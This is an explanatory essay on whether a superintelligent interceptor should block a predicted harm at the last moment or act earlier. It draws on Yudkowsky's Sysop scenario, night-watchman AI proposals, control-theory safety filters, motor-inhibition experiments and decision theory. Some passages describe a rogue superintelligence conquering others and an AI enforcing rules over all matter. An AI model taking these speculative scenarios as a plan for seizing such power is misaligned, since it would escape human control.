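# Stopping a predicted harm at the last moment or preventing it early

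## What the question is and where it comes from

Last-moment interception of a predicted harm means leaving the would-be wrongdoer unrestricted until the harmful act is under way, then blocking only that act. The alternative, early prevention, is any step taken against the harm before the person begins. The choice comes up mostly in writing about superintelligence, an artificial intelligence enormously more able than any human, because such a system might be quick enough to wait until a finger is on the trigger and still prevent the shot. Much of the relevant debate is older than computers, though. Lawyers have long argued about when someone may use force against a person who has not yet attacked, and criminologists about whether a blocked crime simply happens somewhere else.

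### Daniel, his brother and the gun

Suppose that on Monday a superintelligence predicts that a man called Daniel will shoot his brother on Friday. Daniel owns a gun and has quarrelled with his brother. The superintelligence is the interceptor, meaning that it predicts the harm and can stop it. It can offer Daniel help, take his gun, or detain him until the danger has passed. Or it can leave him alone until Friday and make the gun fail as he pulls the trigger.

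Daniel goes through several stages between Monday and the shot. First he has a thought, that he would like his brother dead. Then he forms the intention to kill him. He prepares by loading the gun, finding out when his brother will be home and driving over. The final act, the last thing he must do for the harm to follow, is pulling the trigger. The harm comes when the bullet hits.

Many people have the thought and never go further. The stages can also pass quickly. A man who grabs a gun during an argument can go through intention, preparation and final act in a few seconds. A good enough prediction can come before all of these stages. On Monday Daniel may not even have had the thought, and if so, an interceptor would be detaining a man who intends no harm.

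The interceptor's options, together with one kind of protection that needs no interceptor, fall into four kinds.

| Kind of intervention | What it means | In Daniel's case |
|---|---|---|
| Early help | Adds options or support before the act and forbids nothing | On Monday someone offers to mediate the quarrel |
| Early restriction | Limits what the person may do before the act | The interceptor takes the gun on Tuesday, or holds Daniel until the weekend |
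| Standing barrier | A fixed obstacle that applies to everyone and needs no prediction about anyone | The brother's front door has a lock, like every other door in the street |
| Last-moment interception | Leaves the person unrestricted until the act is under way, then blocks it | The gun fails on Friday as Daniel pulls the trigger |

Early help and early restriction both begin with a prediction about Daniel in particular, but a wrong prediction does him much less harm when it leads to help. He has an awkward phone call about mediation he doesn't need, rather than spending most of a week in detention. An intervention counts as help only if he can refuse it, so counselling he must attend to keep his gun is a restriction, even if the counsellor is kind.

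The four kinds can also be combined. Someone could send the mediator on Monday and still be ready to jam the gun on Friday, so an argument for last-moment interception is not necessarily an argument against early help. It conflicts more with early restriction.

### Why police rarely face the choice

If the police waited to act until Daniel pulled the trigger, they would usually arrive to find his brother dead. Police are seldom present at the moment of harm, even when the crime is very public. *2000-2024 Active Attack Data* (2025), from ALERRT, an American programme that trains police to respond to such events, covers 597 attacks in places such as shops, schools and streets. Of these, 348, or 58%, ended before the police arrived. The attacker fled in 187 of those cases and committed suicide in 81, and civilians shot or subdued the attacker in the other 80. Even a quick police response is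 too slow to stop a single shot. Officers took three minutes on average to reach active shootings, according to a New York Times report summarised by the NCJA, an American criminal justice association, though the records of response times are incomplete.

*Calling the Police* (Spelman and Brown, 1981) drew on interviews with more than 4,000 victims, witnesses and bystanders in some 3,300 serious crimes in four American cities. It found that the chance of an arrest at the scene depended mostly on how long people took to call, and much less on how long the police took to come, so faster police cars would help less than one might expect. Some people delayed because they were not sure they were seeing a crime. Others dealt with the damage first or had no telephone nearby. Mobile phones have presumably shortened some of these delays, but they don't help a witness who cannot tell whether two brothers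 are fighting or playing.

An even gloomier estimate has circulated for decades but deserves little weight. It is that a London patrol officer can expect to pass within 100 yards of a burglary in progress about once in eight years. Sutton and Hodgson (2013), in *The Problem of Zombie Cops in Voodoo Criminology*, traced it to a pencil-and-paper calculation that the criminologists Clarke and Hough published in 1984. The calculation assumes that officers walk at three miles an hour, eight hours a day, every day of the year, through a city where burglars strike evenly and at random. In practice, burglaries cluster and officers choose where to walk. The other evidence is enough to show that police mostly arrive late.

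In exceptional cases, such as a hostage siege or an undercover sting, officers are already in position and can let a suspect go on a little longer. Otherwise, they must in practice choose between stepping in early on thin evidence and investigating afterwards.

A superintelligence might be both faster than a person and already at the scene. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) describes a mechanical computer, designed on paper by the engineer Eric Drexler, with a clock speed about a million times the maximum firing rate of a human neuron. At that ratio, one second for Daniel would be roughly eleven and a half days for the computer. Clock speed is not the same as speed of thought, so this is only a rough guide, but even at a thousand to one, the second in which Daniel steadies his hand would be about a quarter of an hour for the superintelligence.

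However, stopping the gun takes more than quick thinking. Something that can see Daniel's finger move and act on the firing mechanism must already be in the room, and in every other room where someone might do the same. Last-moment interception therefore requires constant watching, and many people would object to that whatever the interceptor did with what it saw.

### The Sysop Scenario

Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote *Creating Friendly AI* for the Singularity Institute, a non-profit now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Most of the book is about how to build an AI that benefits people and does not harm them. Near the end, he described an early version of last-moment interception while discussing what such an AI might do once it was far more capable than its makers.

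Yudkowsky called it the Sysop Scenario, after the system operator who runs a shared computer. The Sysop is a superintelligence that acts as an operating system for all the matter in the Solar System. He described it as a "living peace treaty with the power to enforce itself." It would do whatever the inhabitants asked unless the request broke the rules of citizenship. For instance, it would refuse to kill someone, give one person more than a fair share of the Solar System's resources, or move somebody's mind into a computer without consent.

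Yudkowsky came to this question through Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora* (1998), in which most of humanity lives as software inside small, densely populated machines called polises. Everyone in the novel is free, immortal, rich and peaceful. Yudkowsky did not see why freedom, immortality and wealth should lead to peace, and he raised two problems.

One is the lone aggressor. Suppose each new superintelligence founds a polis with its own idea of good conduct. Most are decent, and a few are wicked but keep to themselves. Sooner or later one sets out to conquer, and it takes over everyone not already protected by another superintelligence's impregnable defences. Yudkowsky compared this to turning over a deck of cards until the ace of spades appears. If each new polis had an independent one per cent chance of being an aggressor, the chance of founding 500 without an aggressor would be under one per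 cent.

Perfect defences for everybody would stop the aggressor but create the other problem, which Yudkowsky called the "hell polis". A ruling class could create trillions of conscious victims and torture them, and no outsider could break through its defences to intervene. He thought that either attack or defence might turn out to be stronger at the limit of technology, and he had found a disaster in both cases.

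His answer was a single operating system underneath all the communities. People could still live under different local laws, but the system would intervene if anyone tried to create and abuse another mind. Threats of punishment would not be enough, because a victorious aggressor leaves nobody to punish it and a hell polis is out of reach, so the system has to make the harm impossible to carry out. Daniel's quarrel is much smaller, but a Sysop that protects every citizen from being killed would also protect his brother.

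Yudkowsky comes closest to describing last-moment interception in a footnote about objections to the Sysop. One objection was that the frustration of people who simply hate the idea might outweigh the frustration of people trapped in hell polises. He replied that the Sysop could keep such frustration small by becoming invisible to anyone who disliked even the appearance of interference. That person could use his own share of matter however he liked until he started making it into a laser pointed at your house. He would then get an "illegal operation" error, as if the physical world were a program refusing a command.

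In the same footnote, Yudkowsky called this picture "incredibly anthropomorphic" and said it sounded like a child's fantasy. He did not offer it as a design. He wanted to keep the point that a system able to do anything need not meddle in everything, which is a weaker claim than that the last moment is the best time to stop a crime.

He also wrote that the merit of the whole scenario depended on its predicted outcome. If someone showed that neither problem was real, or that a Sysop would not solve them, he would lose his reason for favouring it. He treated the objections as factual statements too, which could count decisively against a Sysop if they were true. Two of them, that no single entity can be trusted with power and that it is unsafe to put all one's eggs in one basket, do look like claims about consequences. But his list also includes the objection that it is morally unacceptable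 to impose any one underlying moral rule on everybody, and it is hard to see what observation would settle that. Some of the case for leaving Daniel alone is also hard to settle by observation. A person can think that Daniel has a right to his freedom on Wednesday without first working out how many brothers the policy will save.

### Later versions

Yudkowsky's later essays move towards fixed rules. In *What I Think, If Not Why* (2008) he imagined a beneficial superintelligence that sets up a world with better rules, fades into the background like the laws of nature, and vanishes once nobody needs it. *Free to Optimize* (2009) argues that stable, understandable rules let people steer their own lives. People understand gravity and know it makes no exceptions for individuals, so they learn to use it instead of praying to it to spare their aeroplanes. Yudkowsky wanted a world with rules of this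 kind, "free of meddling gods".

If no gun anywhere will fire at a person, Daniel faces something close to a standing barrier, and he can learn about it the way he learned that stones fall. If a watcher instead studies him all week and decides on Friday to jam his gun, Daniel is subject to someone's judgement. His brother survives either way, and an onlooker on Friday might see no difference.

More recent proposals use a different name, "night watchman", after the night-watchman state, a government that protects people's rights and does little else. The philosopher Robert Nozick popularised the idea. *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* (Neyman, 2025) proposes a superintelligence that would keep the peace between countries. If Russia prepared to invade Poland, the superintelligence would warn Russia that the invasion would fail, and if Russia went ahead, it would destroy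 the weapons without injuring anyone. Neyman would leave one-off murders to ordinary governments, so this night watchman would do nothing about Daniel.

A quarter of a century later, Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) extends the idea to other stars, with the lone aggressor and the hell polis still among the dangers it addresses. Every probe leaving the Solar System would carry a superintelligent nightwatchman, because news of a conquered galaxy might take millions of years to reach its neighbours, far too late for punishment. The nightwatchman would enforce a short code, mainly against seizing others' property, destroying the universe and creating astronomical suffering, and would otherwise let the colonists govern themselves.

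Like the 2001 footnote, these proposals forbid only a short list of things, but they are less committed to acting late. Neyman's system raises concerns while the army is still preparing, and Forethought would have the nightwatchman monitor industrial build-up and the creation of rival superintelligences long before anyone launches anything. An interceptor that forbids only a few things can still act early, so the case for acting late needs separate arguments.

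### The case for waiting until Friday

The case for waiting rests on three claims. The first is that waiting leads to fewer mistakes. Once the gun is raised, the interceptor has more evidence than it had on Monday, so it should stop fewer false positives, meaning people who would not have done the predicted harm. The second is that waiting respects Daniel more, because he keeps his liberty and the chance to change his mind, and nobody treats him as a killer before he has tried to kill. The third is that waiting is safe enough, because the block will work and the brother will not suffer much in the meantime.

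Each could be true without the others. A perfect predictor would make no more mistakes on Monday than on Friday, so the argument for waiting would have to rest on respect. A clumsy interceptor might scrupulously respect Daniel but fail to save his brother.

Whether waiting is safe also depends on when the interceptor has to act, and the laser example in Yudkowsky's footnote doesn't settle that. The error comes when the man tries to turn matter into a laser aimed at the house, before he fires it. For Daniel, the matching moment might be when he loads the gun in his kitchen or, after a drive across town, when he points it at his brother.

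## What counts as the last moment

Loading the gun and aiming it can both seem like the last moment, partly because the phrase can mean either of two deadlines. One is Daniel's point of no return, after which he can't stop his own act. The other is the interceptor's last safe moment, the latest time at which it can still save Daniel's brother.

Daniel's last chance to change his mind can come before or after the interceptor's last chance to prevent the harm. If the interceptor can jam the gun until the instant the firing pin strikes, Daniel's chance ends slightly earlier, when he can no longer stop his finger. The gap is longer if he pushes a boulder off the hill above his brother's house, because he can do nothing more once it is rolling, but the interceptor may have half a minute to divert it. A slow interceptor's chance ends before Daniel's. Police officers three minutes away have to set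 off at least three minutes before the shot, and Daniel can change his mind for nearly all of that time.

If Daniel's last chance to change his mind comes before the interceptor's last chance to stop him, the interceptor can in principle wait until he can no longer change his mind, so it blocks only people who would have gone through with it. If the interceptor's last chance comes first, it has to act against some people who would have stopped on their own, and it can't find out which ones without risking their victims' lives.

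### Safe sets and the last-resort filter

Control theory, the mathematics of steering machines, defines exactly the last moment when an interceptor can still prevent a harm. Engineers use it to build safety filters, which monitor a person's or program's commands to a car or robot and override any that would lead to a crash. *Safety with Agency* (Oh, Lidard and colleagues, 2025) gives the definition for a filter that assists racing drivers.

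The state of the system, written x, includes the position and speed in the case of a car. The failure set contains every state that already counts as a failure, such as being off the track or touching another car. A function g(x) measures the safety margin, which is negative inside the failure set and zero or more outside it. The maximal safe set contains all the states from which some course of action keeps the car out of the failure set indefinitely.

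In some states, the harm has not happened yet but can no longer be prevented. A car one metre from a wall at 30 metres per second has not crashed, but no brakes can stop it in time. *Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2021) describes a simpler case, in which a vehicle is exactly at the permitted limit and still moving forward, so its inertia will carry it across. In *Human-AI Safety* (2024), Bajcsy and Fisac regard it as the field's fundamental problem that an action can break no rule now and still make a later disaster unavoidable.

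The safety value function V(x) separates the doomed states from the safe ones. It gives the smallest margin the car will ever have from now on if someone drives it as safely as possible. If V(x) is zero or more, the state is in the maximal safe set. If it is negative, failure will follow whatever anybody does. The function satisfies a recursive equation:

V(x) = min{ g(x), max over u of V(f(x, u)) }

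Here u is an action, such as braking or turning, and f(x, u) is the state one step later. The inner part is the highest value among the states that the available actions lead to. The outer part takes the smaller of that value and the current margin, because being safe later doesn't undo a crash now. V appears on both sides, so the usual method is to start with V equal to g and apply the equation repeatedly until the values settle.

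The last-resort filter passes the driver's commands through unchanged while V(x) is above zero. When V(x) reaches zero, the filter takes over completely and applies the safest action available.

Engineers call this design least restrictive. Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* that no control can prevent failure from a state where V(x) is negative, so the filter must act when V(x) reaches zero. If it acted sooner, it would take control from a driver it could still have saved later. *A Reachability-based Safety Certificate for Dynamical System Motion Policies* (2026) similarly proves that, for robots following a fixed rule of motion, a filter built on the largest safe set never intervenes in a state that another correct method would have passed as safe.

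Many practical filters intervene sooner. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (2026) compared three designs on a simulated vehicle that had to avoid a disc. Two rejected many states from which the vehicle could have continued before switching to its escape route. The third, called gatekeeper, searches over possible switching times, so it leaves the original controller in charge more often.

"Least restrictive" refers only to how long the filter waits before acting. Once it acts, it overrides the driver entirely, which can cause jerky motion. The racing drivers Oh and colleagues tested preferred a smoother filter.

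Applying this to Daniel takes one change, because he and the interceptor have separate means of affecting what happens, whereas a driver and a filter share the same brakes. *Timely Activation of Safety Filters via One-Step Reachability Expansion* (Borquez, 2026) uses a version of the mathematics with a disturbance, an influence the filter doesn't control and must assume will be as harmful as possible. If Daniel takes the place of the disturbance, V(x) shows whether the interceptor could still save his brother however Daniel behaved, without any prediction of what Daniel wants.

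Guaranteeing safety against anything a person could do requires drastic restrictions if the interceptor is slow. Anyone holding a loaded gun in the same room as his brother could shoot him within a second. To guarantee safety, police three minutes away would have to restrict every armed visitor, including the great majority who mean no harm. Bajcsy and Fisac think an AI system should be able to keep people safe under any conceivable human behaviour, but they acknowledge that rigidly pessimistic assumptions have often made machines overcautious. An interceptor that can jam any gun at any instant can assume the worst about everyone while interfering with very few people.

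### A braking example

Suppose a car is travelling towards an obstacle at 30 metres per second (108 kilometres an hour), and its brakes slow it by 7.5 metres per second every second. Its stopping distance is the speed squared divided by twice the deceleration, or 900 / 15 = 60 metres. If the margin g(x) is the distance to the obstacle and the car can only brake, V(x) is that distance minus 60. V(x) is 20 when the obstacle is 80 metres away and minus 10 when it is 50 metres away, by which point the car can no longer avoid hitting it.

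A delay between the decision and the braking moves the deadline back by 30 metres for every second.

| Delay before the brakes act | Distance covered during the delay | Last safe moment, as distance from the obstacle | Time left before impact at unchanged speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 m | 60 m | 2.0 s |
| 0.1 s | 3 m | 63 m | 2.1 s |
| 1.5 s | 45 m | 105 m | 3.5 s |

Suppose the driver has the 1.5-second delay and the filter has the 0.1-second delay. The driver must decide to brake by 105 metres, but the filter can wait until 63 metres. In the 42 metres between, only the filter can still stop the car in time. The filter's shorter delay puts its deadline after the driver's, which is the favourable order because every driver who was going to stop in time has already decided to brake when the filter acts.

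Faster reactions help less and less, however. Cutting the delay from 1.5 seconds to 0.1 lets the driver get 42 metres closer before having to react, and removing the last tenth of a second adds only three more. Even with no delay, the driver needs 60 metres to brake. Brakes twice as strong would reduce that to 30. Similarly, a superintelligence that thinks a million times faster than Daniel but can only telephone the police must still call early enough for them to intervene.

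Experiments and simulations show the same effect of delay. In *The Berlin Brain-Computer Interface*, Blankertz, Acqualagna and colleagues (2016) say a human driver takes around one second to brake effectively in an emergency. They also describe a driving-simulator study in which a computer detected the intention to brake from brain and muscle signals, which could have saved about 130 milliseconds, or 3.66 metres at 100 kilometres an hour. In *Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation* (2023), a filter that protected simulated pedestrians began braking earlier when there was a longer delay in receiving their positions.

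The filter also has to allow for the right delay. *Integral Control Barrier Functions with Input Delay* (2026) simulated a cruise-control filter that did not account for brake lag, and the filter broke both of its safety limits. A more cautious design stayed within them even when the real delay was twice the assumed delay.

### Why a real filter needs a margin

Intervening at exactly V(x) = 0 would require continuous checking, a perfect model and exact knowledge of the safe set. Without these, a filter has to act somewhat earlier.

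If a filter inspects the car ten times a second, the car moves three metres between inspections. Even if the brakes work instantly, the filter can act too late. When an inspection finds the car 61 metres from the obstacle, V(x) is 1, so the filter does nothing. At the next inspection the car is 58 metres away, two metres too close to stop in time. Borquez proposes intervening in any state from which the system could cross the boundary before the next check, which in this example means acting at 63 metres.

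Borquez tested the idea on a simulated robot car that had to cross a small enclosure containing four round obstacles, under a controller designed to ignore them. There were 100 runs at each of four checking intervals, from 0.1 to 0.4 seconds. With a filter that intervened at the original boundary, 5 to 11 runs in each hundred avoided collisions, compared with 67 to 86 with the earlier boundary.

The margin helped, but 14 to 33 percent of runs still failed, even though the filter had perfect information about the robot's position and an exact model of its motion. Borquez attributes the remaining failures to calculating the safe set as if control were continuous. The calculation also used a grid with squares two centimetres wide, and the typical collision was less than two centimetres deep, so the coarse grid may also have contributed. Oddly, the filter did better when it checked less often.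 Borquez's likely explanation is that the worst-case margin grows with the interval between checks and becomes larger than this controller required.

Models of the world are also uncertain. On a wet road, the same car might slow by only 5 metres per second each second and need 90 metres to stop. If the filter used a dry-road model and braked 60 metres from the obstacle, the car would hit it at about 17 metres per second. Daniel's behaviour is presumably much harder to model than a car braking on a wet road.

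Finally, the safe set is often only an estimate, because the computation needed to find it exactly grows exponentially with the number of variables in the state. The filter in *Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee* (Park, Sung and Ahn, 2026) does not compute the set in advance. Before each command takes effect, the filter samples many possible continuations. If at least one is safe, it allows the command and stores that continuation as an escape route. If none is safe, it follows the escape route it stored earlier.

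The method can miss a safe continuation and intervene unnecessarily. The probabilistic guarantee limits such mistakes. If the filter samples at least (2/ε)(ln(1/β) + 1) continuations and finds none safe, then with confidence 1 − β, a further random sample would be safe with probability at most ε. For ε = 0.1 and β = 10⁻¹⁶, that takes 757 samples. The guarantee depends on how the filter draws its samples. Safety comes instead from the stored escape route, and the proof assumes that the filter has a correct model of how the vehicles move.

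Park and colleagues then tested the filter on a learned driving program at a simulated crossroads, with 100 test cases for each number of vehicles. Without the filter, vehicles collided in 4 cases with three vehicles, 12 with four and 15 with five. The filter prevented all of these collisions, but it intervened in 8, 21 and 38 cases respectively. With five vehicles, 23 of the 38 interventions therefore came in cases that would have ended without a collision. These amount to false positives, and they occurred even though the filter was designed to wait as long as it safely could. The needless interventions delayed some vehicles slightly, but a margin that led an interceptor to detain people would harm them much more.

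### When a person can no longer stop

Daniel's own deadline depends on his brain and muscles. Electrodes on the scalp can pick up a slow change in voltage, called the readiness potential, a second or more before a spontaneous movement. Schultze-Kraft (2016), in *Brain-Computer Interfaces for Cognitive Neuroscience and Advanced Mental State Assessment*, describes an experiment on whether a person can still stop the movement after this signal begins.

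The research team recruited twelve people but analysed data from only ten, because a computer could barely recognise the signal in the other two. Each participant sat with one foot near a pedal and watched a light on a screen. Once the light had been green for two seconds, they could press the pedal whenever they liked, unless it turned red. They won points for pressing while the light was green and lost points for pressing after it turned red.

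In the first stage, the light turned red at random times, and the team used the recordings to train the computer to recognise brain activity that came before a press. In the second and third stages, the computer turned the light red whenever it detected that activity. Before the third stage, the experimenters told participants that the computer was predicting them and asked them to be unpredictable. A sensor on the calf recorded when the muscle became active, which marked the start of the movement.

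Participants pressed the pedal before any red light in 66.5% of trials in the first stage, but in only about 31% in the other two. Knowing about the computer's predictions didn't help them. But they hardly ever moved if the light turned red more than about 200 milliseconds before the muscle became active. If it turned red later, they could not avoid starting to move, though they could often stop before the pedal went down. Schultze-Kraft therefore distinguishes two points of no return, one for starting the movement and a later one for completing it.

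Another possible explanation was that the computer never predicted a movement more than 200 milliseconds ahead, so nobody had an early warning to obey. To check, the team had the computer keep the light green in 40% of the later-stage trials and only record its predictions. Many came more than 200 milliseconds before the movement, which suggests that people who saw an early red light were cancelling movements. A second brain signal, with a different source, gave weaker support. It distinguished the trials with a red light and no movement from a baseline with 58.9% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. Some of those red-light trials were probably cancelled movements and others false alarms.

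People take roughly 200 milliseconds to react to a stop signal, so much of the 200-millisecond delay may be the time needed to see the red light and respond. Someone who changes his mind without a prompt might have a slightly different deadline. *Probing for Intentions* cites work by Matsuhashi and Hallett that used another method and put the point of no return at about 130 milliseconds before the action.

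People can also reverse a movement that has physically begun. In *Force monitoring reveals single trial dynamics of motor control in a stop signal task*, Ramawat, Marc and colleagues (2024) asked 19 adults to hold down a mouse button and lift their finger when an arrow appeared, unless a stop sign followed. In an average of 42 trials per person, the finger began to ease off and then pressed down again before the button came up. The results suggest that the button always comes up once the pressure falls below a certain level, and a trigger presumably has a similar threshold.

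An interceptor might struggle to tell when Daniel has passed his point of no return. Blankertz and colleagues expect that point to vary from trial to trial and say it may be impossible to identify in a single trial. A superintelligence might have better instruments than scalp electrodes. If it doesn't, the only way to be sure that Daniel won't stop is to let the trigger travel all the way and then block the gun.

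A pedal press also has little in common with killing a brother. Participants chose only whether and when to press, and the only stake was a small bonus that depended partly on how long they waited. *Consciousness, decision making, and volition* mentions experiments suggesting that the readiness potential found before arbitrary choices is absent before more deliberate ones. If that is right, a computer trained on pedal presses might not detect Daniel's decision.

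The participants also wanted to stop when the light turned red, because they lost points for pressing. The experiment measured how late people can cancel a movement when they have a reason to. It can't show how often a man who has loaded a gun and driven across town will want to stop. It also doesn't show that forming a plan on Wednesday commits him to acting on Friday, since it tested movements that people planned and made within seconds. The 200 milliseconds apply to one movement at a time. Daniel has only one trigger pull to cancel, but a man who beats his brother to death strikes many blows and could stop after any of them.

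## How prediction improves and options shrink as the act approaches

Between Monday and Friday, the interceptor can learn more about whether Daniel will shoot his brother, but it has fewer and fewer ways to stop him. On Monday it could send a mediator, take the gun or detain him. Once his finger is on the trigger, it can only make the gun fail. Whether it should wait depends on how fast its predictions improve and how much less reliable its remaining options are than the earlier ones.

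### The value of finding out more

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that free evidence cannot lower the expected quality of a decision. The philosopher Frank Ramsey had reached the result earlier in an unpublished note. In *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, Torsell (2024) found another early version in a paper Hosiasson published in 1931.

Someone who has seen the evidence can still do whatever looked best beforehand, and will change course only if something else now looks better. Let U(a) be the value of the outcome after action a, let e be the evidence, and let E stand for an average weighted by probability. Then

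max over a of E[U(a)] ≤ E[ max over a of E[U(a) | e] ]

The left side is the expected value of choosing one action now. The right side is the expected value of seeing the evidence first and then choosing the best action.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that Daniel will try to shoot his brother, and nobody can stop him once he tries. Detaining him causes a loss of 5 units, and a killing causes a loss of 100. If the interceptor has to decide on Monday, it detains him, because leaving him free would cause an average loss of 10. Now suppose a free and perfectly reliable report will arrive on Wednesday, while there is still time to act. The interceptor can wait for the report and detain Daniel only in the 10% of cases where he would have tried. The average loss falls to 0.5, so the report is worth 4.5 units.

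The break-even probability here is 5%, because a 5% chance of losing 100 is as bad as losing 5 for certain. *An Approximate Nonmyopic Computation for Value of Information* (1991), which is about diagnosis, gives the general rule that one should act if and only if the probability, given the evidence so far, is above the point where acting and not acting have equal utility. Evidence is therefore worth having only if it might move the probability across that point. If Wednesday's report could at best lower Daniel's 10% to 6%, the report would be worthless because the interceptor would detain him anyway.

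Good's theorem has conditions that an interceptor could easily break. *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) lists several, including that the decision-maker's actions must not change the probabilities of the things it is uncertain about. The guarantee can fail in strategic situations, where people respond to each other. If Daniel knows the interceptor is leaving him alone until Friday to gather evidence, he might hide his preparations or shoot on Tuesday. *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* calls the theorem's unqualified conclusion "clearly false". Wheeler, who defends the principle, replies that the supposed exceptions all involve a hidden cost of learning, which the decision-maker can weigh like any other cost once it is made explicit.

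The dispute makes little practical difference to Daniel's case, since both sides agree that evidence may not be worth gathering when doing so uses time or other resources. *Held-out evidence resolves follow-up measurement decisions in biological screens* (2026) formalizes this for laboratory work. The chance to measure again before committing has an option value, but its net value can be negative after subtracting the expense of the measurement and the losses from delay. In *Can free evidence be bad*, Bradley and Steele raise the more technical difficulty that the theorem does not carry over to decision-makers with imprecise beliefs. An interceptor that could only place Daniel's chance of shooting between 2% and 30% would have no guarantee that even free evidence was worth having.

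### Steps that nobody can undo

Economists developed a related argument about building on wild land. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) and work by Henry the same year point out that a developer can always build later but cannot restore a wilderness after building on it. If people will know more about the land's value in ten years, building today gives up the chance to use that knowledge. The OECD defines the resulting "quasi-option value" as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. Losing this value adds to the ordinary costs of building now.

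Hanemann (1985) points out in *Quasi-Option Value* that Arrow and Fisher assumed the information would arrive with time whether or not anyone built. Detention, however, prevents the information from arriving. If Daniel spends Friday in a cell, nobody finds out whether he would have driven to his brother's house. He loses days he can't get back, and the interceptor loses evidence about its accuracy. An interceptor that detained everyone it suspected would never learn how many were false positives.

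Early help can have the opposite effect. Daniel replies to an offer of mediation on Monday, and his reply is evidence. *Information and the concept of option value* (Hanemann, 1989) found that some conclusions about option value change when the choice is among many levels of development instead of all or nothing. An interceptor can also choose among many levels of action, so the best response to weak evidence may be a small step that produces better evidence.

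However, irreversibility can also count against waiting, because a killing cannot be undone. Waiting keeps the interceptor's options open only until the last safe moment, the latest time at which it can still prevent the harm, and the options left just before then may work less well than those it had earlier.

### Ten attempts among a million people

Suppose that ten people in a million will attempt a certain harm, all at about the same time. An interceptor can act on one of three signals. Each signal flags nine of the ten attempters, but the later signals flag far fewer people by mistake.

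| When the signal comes | Attempters it flags | Others it flags by mistake | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| A month ahead | 9 | about 10,000 (1% of the rest) | 0.09% |
| An hour ahead | 9 | about 100 (0.01% of the rest) | 8% |
| At the final act | 9 | 1 | 90% |

The month-ahead signal wrongly flags only 1% of the people who would do nothing, but detaining everyone it flags would still mean locking up more than 1,100 harmless people for each attempter. At the final act, the one false positive might be a man pulling the trigger of a gun he knows is empty, who would lose almost nothing if the trigger jammed.

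Suppose that detention a month ahead stops an attempt with probability 0.999, and blocking the final act stops it with probability 0.99. Among the nine attempters the signal flags, early detention lets through 9 × 0.001 = 0.009 harms on average, and waiting lets through 9 × 0.01 = 0.09. Waiting therefore allows 0.081 more harms on average, or about one for every twelve times this situation comes up, but it avoids 10,009 detentions. It is the better policy unless one harm is worse than 10,009 / 0.081, or roughly 124,000, detentions.

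If each detention lasts a month, 124,000 detentions add up to more than 10,000 years. A murder victim might lose 50 years of life. On these numbers, someone could think a year lost to death is a hundred times worse than a year in detention and still favour waiting.

Police who could not intervene at the final act would have to detain people early or not at all, and early detention would be the better choice once one harm was worse than about 1,100 detentions. Adding a late block that works 99% of the time raises that threshold about 111-fold. The same weak evidence might therefore justify detention by a slow police force but fall far short of justifying it by a force fast enough to intervene at the final act.

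Acting at an intermediate time can also be better than acting at the earliest or latest moment. Suppose action an hour ahead works with probability 0.995, and that an hour's restriction is as bad for each person as a month's detention, an assumption that counts unfairly against acting then. Acting an hour ahead would restrict 109 people and let through 0.045 harms. It is better than waiting for the final act if one harm is worse than about 2,400 detentions, and better than detention a month ahead unless one harm is worse than about 275,000. An hour ahead is therefore the best of the three times for a very wide range of harms.

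### The general rule and catastrophic harms

The example follows from a simple rule. Let p be the share of early flags that are correct, s₁ the chance that early detention stops an attempt, s₂ the chance that the late block does, H the cost of the harm and C the cost of one detention. Detaining someone early makes a difference only if that person is a real attempter whom the late block would have failed to stop. On average it prevents p(s₁ − s₂) harms per person detained. Early detention is better when

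p(s₁ − s₂)H > C, or equivalently H / C > 1 / [p(s₁ − s₂)]

This assumes that both signals catch the same number of attempters and that a mistaken late block does almost no damage. The next table shows how many detentions one harm must outweigh before early detention is the better choice.

| Share of early flags that are correct | Late block 0.0009 less reliable | Late block 0.009 less reliable | Late block 0.09 less reliable |
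|---|---|---|---|
| 0.09% | 1.24 million | 124,000 | 12,000 |
| 8% | 13,500 | 1,300 | 130 |
| 100% | 1,100 | 110 | 11 |

The rule reverses for harms that are bad enough. Suppose someone considers one death as bad as 10,000 detentions, which makes 124,000 detentions about as bad as twelve deaths. On the example's numbers, the interceptor should wait to stop a man who will shoot his brother, but act early against someone planning a bomb that would kill a hundred people. For a pathogen that would kill a million, waiting would be better only if the late block failed no more than about one extra time per nine million attempts compared with early detention. It is hard to see how anyone could establish that, since it would take millions of trials.

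Catastrophic plots are also much rarer than ordinary killings, which weakens the case for acting early. If would-be users of the pathogen are a thousand times rarer than the attempters in the example and the signal still wrongly flags 1% of everyone, the share of correct flags falls about a thousandfold. The threshold rises from 124,000 detentions to about 124 million, or some 12,000 deaths. A million deaths still exceeds that threshold, so acting early is still the better choice on this calculation, but it would mean detaining about 80 million people worldwide.

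Few people would accept that, and the rule does not require it. The rule compares waiting with one early step, and a less burdensome step has a smaller C. Locking up dangerous pathogens inconveniences a few laboratories and requires no prediction about any individual. Severity is a good reason to act early, but when the signal is weak it does little to justify drastic action against individuals.

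### Safeguards in layers

An interceptor can also act at several moments. If a locked door fails to stop an attacker one time in ten and a late block fails one time in a hundred, the two together fail one time in a thousand, provided the failures are independent. The general formula is

P(both fail) = P(door fails) × P(block fails, given that the door failed)

Independence means the block is no more likely to fail when the door has failed. Without independence, the last term could be as high as 1, in which case the second layer would add nothing.

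In the example with a million people, each signal misses one attempter in ten. Suppose a single predictor produces all the signals, and they all miss the same person. The predictor might have learned that killers quarrel with their victims first, and so miss a man who poisons a brother he gets along with to get an inheritance. Nobody would send him a mediator, detain him or prepare to block him. Early detention and a late block together would then let through 1.00009 harms on average, almost entirely because of him, compared with about 0.11 if the two signals missed people independently.

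Waiting lets through 0.081 more harms than early detention, but either policy alone lets through one whole harm because the signal misses one attempter. An interceptor with this problem would save more lives by finding a way to detect such attempters than by choosing a better moment to act.

Layers of protection are more likely to fail independently if they rely on different things. The brother's front door keeps out both the poisoner and the gunman, regardless of what anyone predicted about them. A device that jams any gun pointed at a person would also stop some attackers the predictor missed. But if a superintelligence controls both the predictions and the device, a single software fault or successful hacker could disable both at once.

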